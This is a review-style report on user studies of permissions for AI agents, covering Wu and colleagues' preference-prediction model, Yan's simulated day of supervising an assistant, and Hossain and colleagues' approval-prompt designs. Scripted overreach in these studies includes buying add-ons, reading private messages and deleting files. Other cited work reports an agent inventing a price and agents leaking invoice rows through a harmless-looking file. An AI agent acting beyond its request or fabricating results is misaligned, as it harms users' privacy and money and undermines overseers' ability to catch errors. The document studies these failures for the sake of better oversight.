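Wu and colleagues used a language model to help write 65 user requests involving 21 tools and 142 types of data. The requests covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, most of them about several pieces of data. In five of the 20, the researchers added data that the tool did not need, to imitate an agent that had made a mistake or been manipulated. Every question warned that MIRA or the apps might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Before the permission questions, participants answered questions about privacy, because the researchers wanted them to be as careful as they would be with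 a real assistant.

### Sharing too much and too little

The paper's text gives both 95.1% and 82.8% as the share of people who chose "always share" at least once. Its chart supports 82.8%, and the 95.1% probably counts everyone who chose either "always share" or "never share". Fewer people, 68.0%, chose "never share" at least once.

Wu and colleagues judged whether a permission was appropriate by listing what each tool does and what data it needs to do it. Sharing any other data counted as over-permissioning, and withholding data the tool needed counted as under-permissioning. By this standard, no participant answered every request appropriately, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data. 3.0% never shared too much, and 8.9% never shared too little.

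Wu and colleagues describe over-permissioning as the much more common error, with 90% of participants over-permissioning in at least 15.4% of requests. The 15.4% is probably a share of the requests for unnecessary data, because if it were a share of all requests, at most 10% of participants could have answered 90% of requests appropriately.

This standard is based on what the task needs, not what the person wants. Someone who would rather type in a passport number than let an agent send it has made a good choice by their own preferences, but the study counts the refusal as under-permissioning. People withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, passport information 54.0% and Social Security numbers 46.3%. Wu and colleagues accept that many of these refusals were deliberate, and note that a made-up name for the child would sometimes be enough.

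But the paper's evidence that the refusals were deliberate is thin. Of the people who withheld their Social Security number, 36.8% had named finance as a domain where privacy concerned them. The questionnaire asked for three domains. If it offered the study's eight domains, people choosing at random would have named finance 37.5% of the time.

Over-permissioning looks more like a mistake, since few people have a reason to give a tool data it cannot use. The clearest example was the name of the user's workspace in a program such as Slack, which people shared unnecessarily 88.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the tool needed it. People may also not have cared, because a workspace name is not very sensitive.

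When MIRA asked for unnecessary data, the proportion of people who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people grant less once an agent makes mistakes. But these figures seem to compare the five questions containing mistakes with the other 15, so the first increase could be due to people having fewer chances to choose "always share". Fewer chances cannot explain the rise in "never share", which suggests that many people spotted data they did not want to give but does not show that they trusted MIRA less afterwards.

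### Whether people thought the agent needed the data

The study did measure one belief separately from choice, by asking participants in five further questions to select the tools and data they thought MIRA would need for a task. Wu and colleagues compared these selections with the permission answers. The table adds together the two kinds of "yes".

| Did the tool need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared | Chose "always share" |
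|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 41.8% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 16.6% |

When the tool did not need the data, the odds that a participant shared it were about six times as high if they thought the tool needed it. This difference is larger than in any of the phone studies, and it fits those studies' finding that people base their decisions on whether a request suits the app's purpose.

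Part of the difference may come from the type of data. If people mostly overestimated the need for harmless items, such as workspace names, they might have shared those items anyway. The paper does not compare beliefs about the same type of data, or report whether the same people shared less when they judged the need correctly. People also shared more than a third of the data they had correctly identified as unnecessary, so their beliefs did not fully determine their choices.

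The study measured participants' understanding of what a task needs separately from their preferences, but it didn't measure their understanding of the permission itself. It didn't ask them what "always share" would allow, such as whether letting a travel tool have a passport number once would cover every later trip, or what the tool could do with the number afterwards.

### What predicted the answers

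Sharing varied widely by domain, with people choosing "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment and 22.2% in finance. It also varied by tool within a domain. In travel, people chose "always share" for 50.8% of the data that went to a weather tool but only 17.8% of the data involving cloud storage, where the agent always sought documents such as passport scans.

Almost everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, but people split nearly evenly on account credentials and employment details.

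Privacy attitudes predicted choices less reliably. People who named travel as a concern chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% among all participants. But naming finance made no difference, and people who named entertainment chose "always share" slightly more often than average.

Flemings and Annavaram found something similar when they used nine language models to predict individual answers from five studies, including this one. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers when given a person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI, compared with 36.3% when given no information about the person. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone.

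A person's other answers were more informative. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart home, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

Other people's answers also helped. Wu and colleagues report that 69.7% of pairs of participants who saw the same requests had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data. Some of this similarity was inevitable because, for every tool, people said yes to more than 70% of requests. Two people who each said yes to a random 80% of requests would agree on 68% of them on average.

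### How the prediction model works

Wu and colleagues first removed every "ask me next time" answer, which was more than half of all answers, so the model had to predict only permanent answers. They also dropped people who had given permanent answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people, of which 5,244 were "always share" and 2,319 were "never share".

It combines two methods. In the first, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, is given a description of the person, including their age group, education, use of AI and views on privacy. It is also given their earlier decisions, each with the user's request, the tool and the type of data. The model then predicts whether the person would allow a new request and rates its confidence in the prediction.

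The second method is collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films that similar viewers liked. The software represents each person and each permission request as a list of numbers, learned from who allowed what. To make a prediction, it multiplies the two lists together item by item and adds up the results:

score = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p stands for the person's numbers and r for the request's numbers. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software predicts that the person will share the data.

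Wu and colleagues combined the methods by adding the most confident collaborative-filtering predictions, which covered 35.0% of requests, to o3-mini's input. Adding all the predictions made the results worse. They tested the model by hiding a fifth of the questions at a time and predicting the answers from the rest.

The combined model was right 85.1% of the time, slightly better than o3-mini without the added predictions (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). Wu and colleagues also varied how much of each person's history the model could see:

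| User requests in the person's history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

Because 69.3% of the decisions were "always share", a program that always guessed "share" would be right more often than the model without history, but it would never withhold any data. Even with the full history, the model wrongly shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

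Wu and colleagues therefore suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user. When the model decided only the cases it was highly confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those cases made up just 25.9% of the decisions. The model also did badly on some of the data that divided people most. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mainly because it withheld them when the person would have agreed to share them.

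### Why predictable choices may not be informed ones

These results show that people did not answer at random, and the differences between finance and entertainment look sensible. But consistent answers are not evidence that people understood the options, because someone who misunderstands an option in the same way each time will also answer consistently. Suppose a man thinks that "always share" lasts only until the current task ends, and chooses it for ten requests. A model that learns his habit will predict all ten choices correctly. If he would have chosen it only three times knowing it was permanent, the model has made seven grants he did not want. Someone who chooses "always share" every time without reading is just as easy to predict.

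Collaborative filtering could also spread a common mistake. If most people share their workspace name because they wrongly think a tool needs it, the software will learn to share it for the next person too. The reported accuracy may not reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues say they left unnecessary data out of most of their later analyses, which may include the prediction tests. If it does, nobody tested how the model handles an agent that requests more data than it needs, which is one of the main dangers the model is meant to guard against.

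A better test of whether a choice was informed is to give people relevant information and see if they change their minds. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues came close to this with phone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). Their 307 participants described their privacy preferences in writing and then answered permission requests. A language model answered the same requests using each person's description. The researchers then showed participants some of the model's decisions and the reasons it gave.

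Participants and the model disagreed about whether to allow a request in 611 cases. When participants later reviewed these cases, they sided with the model in 48.6%, sided against it in 42.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They accepted the model's answer in 59.8% of the cases where they had allowed the request and the model had denied it, compared with 27.3% where they had denied it and the model had allowed it. A system trained on their first answers would have learned many choices they no longer agreed with minutes later.

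Some participants may have deferred to a confident explanation. Groschupp and colleagues did not include a group that saw poor or misleading reasons, so they cannot tell these participants from those who learned something. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a first choice as a settled preference.

Letting an assistant imitate people's choices is reasonable if they can correct it, because it at least spares them prompts about permissions they may never fully understand. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to revoke permissions and give feedback. Michael and Roesner criticise two other proposed systems that learn from users' choices but give them no way to prevent or reverse that learning. But people can correct an assistant only if they notice that it has shared something they would have kept private, and they have few chances to notice when it works silently.

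### What vignettes leave out

MIRA never held anyone's real Social Security number, so sharing one put nobody at risk. Refusing had no consequences either, because no real trip or rent payment depended on it. The warnings and privacy questions probably made people more careful than usual, while the absence of real data probably made them less careful. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so the rates of over- and under-permissioning may not apply to real accounts.

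The website also told participants that MIRA would learn their preferences so that they would never have to decide on each permission separately. This encouraged them to choose standing rules, and some may have done so because the exercise was about training the assistant. People may decide differently when a request comes up during a task. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people in that situation approved many actions outside their original request.

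Wu and colleagues found consistency within a single session of about 18 minutes, which does not show that people would give the same answers a month later or after an agent had embarrassed them. The vignettes also reduced each kind of data to a short label. A participant who let MIRA share "email content" saw only that label for the data, but a real mailbox might contain medical results, password resets and other people's secrets.

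## A simulated day of supervising an agent

Wu and colleagues found that people gave fairly consistent answers about what an agent could share, but the participants were not doing a task when they answered. In a study from August 2026, Yan had 113 people make similar decisions while supervising an AI assistant through a simulated day, during which it sometimes went beyond their requests. They had already said how they wanted it to handle such actions, so Yan could compare their stated preferences with what they allowed.

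### Eighteen actions and three ways to decide

Yan recruited American adults through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants first read about a near future in which one assistant works across email, calendars, transport and banking. They then chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for eight things the assistant might do, two from each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. One was buying an optional add-on or pass that the user had not requested.

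During the day, the assistant sorted out the user's inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. It attempted 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One necessary action appeared as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35", and one overreach action as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". When the decision was theirs, participants saw the action's description with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons and could open a small window to see the tool's technical name. The screen did not show which actions Yan had classified as overreach.

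There were three groups:

- 34 people approved or denied every action themselves.
- 44 people had help from a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which had reviewed the actions before the study. It let eight run automatically and left ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action. The screen explained that "ask" would pause the assistant for a decision and that "never" would block that kind of action for the rest of the session. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside the four kinds and ran automatically.

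### The people who set rules allowed more overreach

The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
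| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly about going travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
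| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The 66.8% in the last column leaves out some of the most cautious people, because anyone who had set "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it. Counting every overreach action, however the system handled it, avoids this problem. By that count, 148 of 245 overreach actions in the rules group went ahead (60.4%), still well above the 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. Leaving out cautious people therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

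Yan preregistered the comparison of how much overreach each design blocked, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). When Yan later applied a stricter correction for six comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant (p = 0.009, compared with p = 0.068 for the difference from the model-review group).

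Two preregistered predictions failed. Setting rules did not reliably save time compared with approving every action. It reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total saving, including the time spent setting the rules, was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6. The rules group's outcomes also did not match people's earlier answers better than the model-review group's did.

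Yan assigned only the first participants at random, then put all later recruits in the rules group because it was smaller than the others. Among the randomly assigned participants, the rules group had only 16 people and did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything (9.8 to 40.2).

The study cannot show which part of the rules design led people to approve more, because the groups differed in what they decided beforehand, how many prompts they saw and which harmless actions interrupted them.

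### Most of the rules were "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. As a result, most overreach actions triggered a prompt to the person who had set the rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

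One reason to choose "ask" is that the categories were broad. Someone who set "never" for spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Yan's counts imply that the six "never" rules outside the private-information category blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones.

Private information was different because both actions in the category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. "Never" would have blocked them without interfering with anything the user needed. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". Those who chose "ask" then approved 32 of the 46 requests they saw. The category's breadth doesn't fully explain why so many left the decision open, because participants had a fairly concrete idea of what it covered. They had just answered two questions about an assistant that opened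 their financial accounts and private messages without being asked. "Ask" was still a defensible choice, since they could not have known that the day held no good reason to read private data.

The answers to those questions also show how "ask" became so common. Each of the 35 people answered two questions about each of the four categories, giving 140 pairs of answers. The two answers differed in 66 pairs, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. That is sensible, since neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both examples. It also fits the psychology paper *Choice under Conflict*, which reports that people put off decisions more often when they have reasons to favor different options.

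In another 22 pairs, however, the person had given the same firm answer twice, either "Do it automatically" or "Never". Only 11 of these became the matching rule, and ten became "ask". The change to "ask" reduced protection where the answer had been "Never" and increased it where the answer had been "Do it automatically", but the paper doesn't report how many of the ten were of each kind.

### Approving what they had said should never happen

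The paper's appendix has the finding closest to the question of belief and choice. People in the rules group saw 56 prompts about overreach that they themselves had earlier answered "Never" to but had then set an "ask" rule for. They approved 24 of the 56 (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

Yan cautions that the approvals broke no rule, because "ask" had left the decision open. People may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case, but the study cannot show why they changed their answers. This analysis, like those of the rules and of approvals at prompts, was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

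People's earlier answers did partly predict what they approved. Yan's figures imply that the airport call had no matching question, which leaves 168 prompts that did. People approved 78 of the 112 prompts (70%) where they had not answered "Never", compared with 43% of the 56 where they had. This comparison is not in the paper, and some people account for several of the prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, answering "Never" seems to have made approval less likely, but far from ruled it out. Even people who had answered "Never" approved somewhat more often than the group that decided everything, which allowed 32% of the same six actions, though with only 56 prompts that difference could be chance.

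The wording of the questions may explain some of the reversals. Each question asked whether the assistant should act "on its own", so a hurried reader could have answered "Never" to mean "never without checking". Approving the action at a prompt would then be consistent with that answer. However, the page defined "Never" in the same terms as the rule, and anyone who objected only to the assistant acting alone could have chosen "Ask me first".

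### Misunderstanding, second thoughts or a useful offer

"Ask" only postpones the decision, though some people may have mistaken it for a protection. Being asked does feel like one. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can send email and change files. When it emailed a professor without showing them the message first, the students rated their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 on average, far higher than for any other task. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues recommend letting users set rules such as always asking before an email goes out, but such a rule protects people only if they refuse the emails they don't want sent.

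Yan's participants are less likely to have misunderstood the setting itself, because the screen told them that "ask" would pause for a decision. They may instead have mispredicted their own behaviour. A woman who sets "ask" for her private messages might fully expect to say no, then say yes because the assistant seems to be making progress on her trip. She would understand the setting and still be wrong about how she would respond to the request. None of the comprehension tests in this field measure people's beliefs about their own later behaviour, and Yan did not ask people what they expected to approve.

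Yan suggests that an interface could correct this before people choose by showing examples of the actions that "ask" would send back to them and estimating how often that would happen. After a user approves several messages to the same recipient, it could also offer a narrower rule that allows messages to that recipient and keeps asking about new ones. Nobody has yet tested whether either change would affect people's choices.

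People may also have understood the setting and changed their minds. The early questions were more general than the prompts, and someone can easily object to an assistant deleting "an old record of yours" but not mind losing a work timesheet. If so, the approvals were better informed than the earlier answers, and it would be a mistake to count them as failures.

But approving something specific doesn't show that a person has thought about it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to their mother about work, and then compare it with an agent's draft that gave away sensitive details. Participants then rated how harmful it would be to reveal each detail. On average, their own messages revealed 15.7% of the details they considered harmful to reveal. The messages they chose revealed 55.0% if people who said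 both were good are counted as accepting the agent's, or 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's are counted. Many explained their choice by the draft's tone or wording and did not mention privacy. Participants judged the harm for themselves, but only after the researchers had pointed out the details, which may have made it seem greater.

Yan collected similar data. At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", but the paper does not report their answers. If most people who had approved an action after saying "Never" were fine with it, that would suggest they had changed their minds. If many had not wanted it, they had probably approved it without much thought.

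Finally, people may have approved actions that looked useful. This would explain why everyone in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport allowed it, while fewer than half allowed the public post about their trip. It would not explain why the rules group approved more than the other two, because all three groups saw the same descriptions. Misunderstanding "ask" doesn't explain that difference well either, since the other groups faced the same overreach prompts and refused more of them. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that any request that reached them had already passed a check, but the study didn't test this.

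### Whether the overreach was unwanted

Yan judged which actions were overreach by comparing them with the day's stated tasks, and participants did not always agree. Across all groups, 98 of the 109 people who saw the request to call the airport approved it, probably because they saw confirming a flight as part of getting someone to the airport. Excluding this request, approval falls to 32%, 40% and 61% in the three groups, and the order of the groups stays the same.

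People seem to be flexible about actions they haven't requested. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, an agent moves a meeting either because the user told it to or after the user only asked it to look for calendar conflicts. The students voted to let the agent act 81% of the time when the user had requested the action and 53% when the user had not. In eight of the 12 unrequested cases, most of them voted to let it act. The ten language models in the same test were much stricter, and their rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not requested the action. Three students with AI experience are a tiny sample, but their votes suggest that many people don't think an agent must always stick to what the user requested.

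The rules design looks less bad when outcomes are judged by what people themselves wanted. About 75% of outcomes matched people's earlier answers in the group that approved everything, and 74% did in the model-review group. The rules group was an estimated 3.3 points below the model-review group, but the interval ran from 10.8 points below to 4.2 above. The rules clearly let through more actions outside the task, but it is much less clear that they let through more actions that people did not want.

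As in Wu and colleagues' study, nothing real was at stake, so the overall approval rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between groups are more trustworthy because all three groups supervised the same simulated day, though the differences might have been smaller with real money at stake. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would tighten their rules after an approval they regretted.

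### Feeling in control

After the day, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7, including that they felt in control and that they clearly understood what each decision allowed or denied. Yan reports high ratings for control in all three groups. None of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and either of the others, although the rules group had let through the most overreach. The study measured comprehension only by participants' own ratings of their understanding, which cannot show whether participants who understood "ask" better used it differently.

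A sense of control could even make people less careful. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein had students fill in a survey for a supposed campus networking site. Some read that the site would publish their profile, and others that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The first group answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions and the second only 61.5%, although the second group's answers were less likely to become public. The researchers conclude that people reveal more when they feel in control over the release of information, even if this leaves them more exposed. Writing rules for an assistant might reassure people in the same way. Yan's rules group did not report reliably more control than the others, so Yan's study does not directly support this, but a single rating at the end of the day could easily have missed a small difference.

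Programmers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught an agent's error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people coding tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error the visible tests did not catch. Participants missed the error in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they missed it. Asking people what they checked before approving may therefore reveal more than asking whether they felt in control.

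In real products, people can also feel more in control than they are. Michael and Roesner found that the software had marked Claude's unapproved email draft as not requiring approval, and that users could not turn this off without blocking the tool or cutting off its access. They argue that frequent prompts can create an appearance of control while companies reduce the control users actually have.

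"Never" would also be less reliable outside the simulation. In the study, Yan had fixed in advance which rule covered each action. A real system has to determine this for unfamiliar tools, so Yan also built software in which a language model sorts tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a test with 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The dangerous tools caught this way would reach the user as "ask" prompts, where Yan's rules group approved two thirds of the overreach they saw.

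## Eighty reviewers and four designs of approval prompt

Yan's participants decided whether to approve each action from a one-line description, and Yan measured their understanding only by asking them to rate it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) both scored participants' comprehension and recorded their approvals. They gave each of 80 people one of four approval prompts, which ranged from a short description of the agent's next action to a full account of what had led up to it.

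### A permitted file with forbidden contents

In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a set of supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the user has let the agent send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. But approving it would give the auditor the invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

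Someone who knows exactly what the permission to send files covers could still approve this request. To refuse it for the right reason, they would have to remember the restriction and know where the file's contents came from.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call a privacy harm "compositional" when each step is lawful alone, the harm requires every step, and together the steps carry information out of the setting where somebody shared it. For example, a person tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. KC and colleagues also describe a cancer survivor whose country's law lets them keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft doesn't mention cancer but does mention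 regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk.

KC and colleagues contrast this with cumulative harm, where every step adds a risk that a reviewer could spot. Hossain and colleagues call the invoice case "cumulative", but it is closer to what KC and colleagues call compositional, because a reviewer who saw only the request to send the file would have no reason to object.

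Software that judges one request at a time has the same difficulty. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which several agents each held part of a set of records, such as customers' names, purchases or insurance claims. An attacker could combine harmless answers from different agents to work out that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was checking for one at home. Agents running on two of the language models blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They blocked 86% to 90% when they shared a record of earlier questions and any one of them could veto an answer.

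*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers cannot test every sequence of steps in advance. People therefore have to judge some sequences while the agent is working, based on what the prompt shows.

### Twelve requests each

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each prompt design. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Six requests broke the user's restriction and six were legitimate. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, while others, like the invoice file, were violations only because of what the agent had done earlier.

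The four prompts showed progressively more, or better organised, information:

- The short description stated the next action and little else.
- The exact details added what the agent would pass to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The linked summary contained the same facts as the full log, but joined the steps that mattered into one statement above the buttons.

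For the invoices, the statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did not cover whether sending the file would break the restriction, so participants had to work that out. They could check the statement by opening the log entries behind it.

| Prompt | Comprehension | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
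| Short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked summary | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People understood more with each fuller prompt and approved fewer unsafe requests, but also slightly fewer legitimate ones. The linked summary took them twice as long as the short description, and they found it much more demanding.

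### Adding facts and organising them

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the linked summary than with the short description. Most of that drop, 22.5 points, came from adding facts rather than organising them.

Hossain and colleagues cared most about the comparison between the full log and the linked summary, because the two differed only in organisation. After they adjusted for the type and length of the task, the order of the requests, and differences between people and scenarios, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the summary. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the summary may have helped a great deal or not at all. Its advantage in comprehension was just as uncertain, at 5.1 points with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8.

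The summary did seem to save about five seconds per decision, although the interval around that estimate only just excluded zero. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a larger saving in a test with eight people, who took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's record in a better-organised display, compared with 145 seconds in an ordinary one.

An equally wide interval around the 22.5-point drop would exclude zero by a wide margin, so adding the facts very probably reduced unsafe approvals. This is unsurprising, because the two plainest prompts showed neither the user's restriction nor the agent's earlier steps. Nobody could have told from "report.csv" and the auditor's name that anything was wrong, so approving the file was reasonable.

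The comprehension scores have the same problem. The paper does not describe the questions, but if any of them concerned the restriction or the origin of a file, people with the plainer prompts would have had to guess. A score of 57.1% would then reflect missing information more than a mistaken mental model. People in Robinson and Bonneau's study of Facebook logins also did best on the kinds of data that the request named.

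The full log also added the restriction and the history together. The restriction is a sentence the user has already written, while the history can run to 12 entries, and the median decision took 15 seconds longer with both. Hossain and colleagues did not test a prompt that showed the restriction without the history. Such a prompt would be quicker to read and might be enough to catch a prohibited recipient, though not the invoice file.

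If the linked summary works by connecting steps, it should help mainly with requests that were bad because of earlier steps. People approved 29 of 80 such requests with the log and 22 of 80 with the summary, a drop of about nine percentage points. For visibly bad requests, approvals fell from 10 of 40 with the log to 7 of 40 with the summary, a drop of about eight points. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference between the two drops, but the results give no sign that the summary worked as its designers intended. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short for these cases and that a small diagram might do better.

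### Better judgement or more refusals

A reviewer who refuses everything never approves an unsafe request, so a fall in unsafe approvals could come from caution alone. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* uses it to score how well people distinguish phishing emails from safe ones. The measure of sensitivity, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

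d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of bad requests that people refused and F is the share of legitimate requests that they refused. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who refuses good and bad requests equally often scores zero. For the short description:

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.26

The sensitivities in this table are this report's own calculation from the published percentages.

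| Prompt | Bad requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Linked summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

People with the linked summary were better at telling bad requests from legitimate ones than people with the short description, not merely more cautious. They refused 75.8% of the bad requests and 14.2% of the legitimate ones. If they had been no better at telling requests apart and had simply refused more, they would have had to refuse about 29% of the legitimate requests to refuse that many bad ones.

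They also became more cautious, since refusals of legitimate requests rose too. The gain in sensitivity, 0.52, is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.06 even if each decision is treated as independent. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Four averages and eighty people

Across the four prompts, unsafe approvals fall in almost a straight line as comprehension rises. The correlation, which the paper does not calculate, is about −0.996, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. This correlation across prompts does not prove that the people who understood a request were the ones who refused it.

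But the correlation is between four pairs of averages, so it may not hold among the 80 individual reviewers. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of a study linking insecticides to infant deaths, gives an invented example with four groups. The group averages of two variables have a correlation of 0.998, but the correlation among individuals is −0.07. Inferring the individual correlation from the group correlation is called the ecological fallacy.

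The totals would look the same whether or not the people who understood were the ones who refused, as with the 200 invented people who connected an assistant to their mail. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* credits the sociologist W. S. Robinson with proving this mathematically.

In the published averages, comprehension also has a correlation of about −0.99 with approval of *legitimate* requests. If the first correlation were evidence that understanding makes people refuse bad requests, this one would be evidence that it makes them refuse good ones too.

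Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they assigned the prompts at random. If they did, the prompts probably caused most of the differences in both comprehension and approvals. But the differences in comprehension may not be why approvals changed. Chrome's redesigned browser warning changed what people did but improved their understanding very little, and a long prompt full of log entries may make people cautious before they understand it.

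The researchers could probably settle much of this with the data they have. The comprehension percentages are consistent with one scored answer per decision (such as 137 right out of 240 for the short description). If so, they could check whether people who saw the same prompt refused bad requests more often when they had answered the question correctly.

### Faster checking and false confidence

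A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that normally shows a long log of its steps with screenshots. In a first study, 12 people asked it, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the child price and made one up, and only three noticed.

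The researchers then designed a display that added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve other people, all employees of a large technology company, each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

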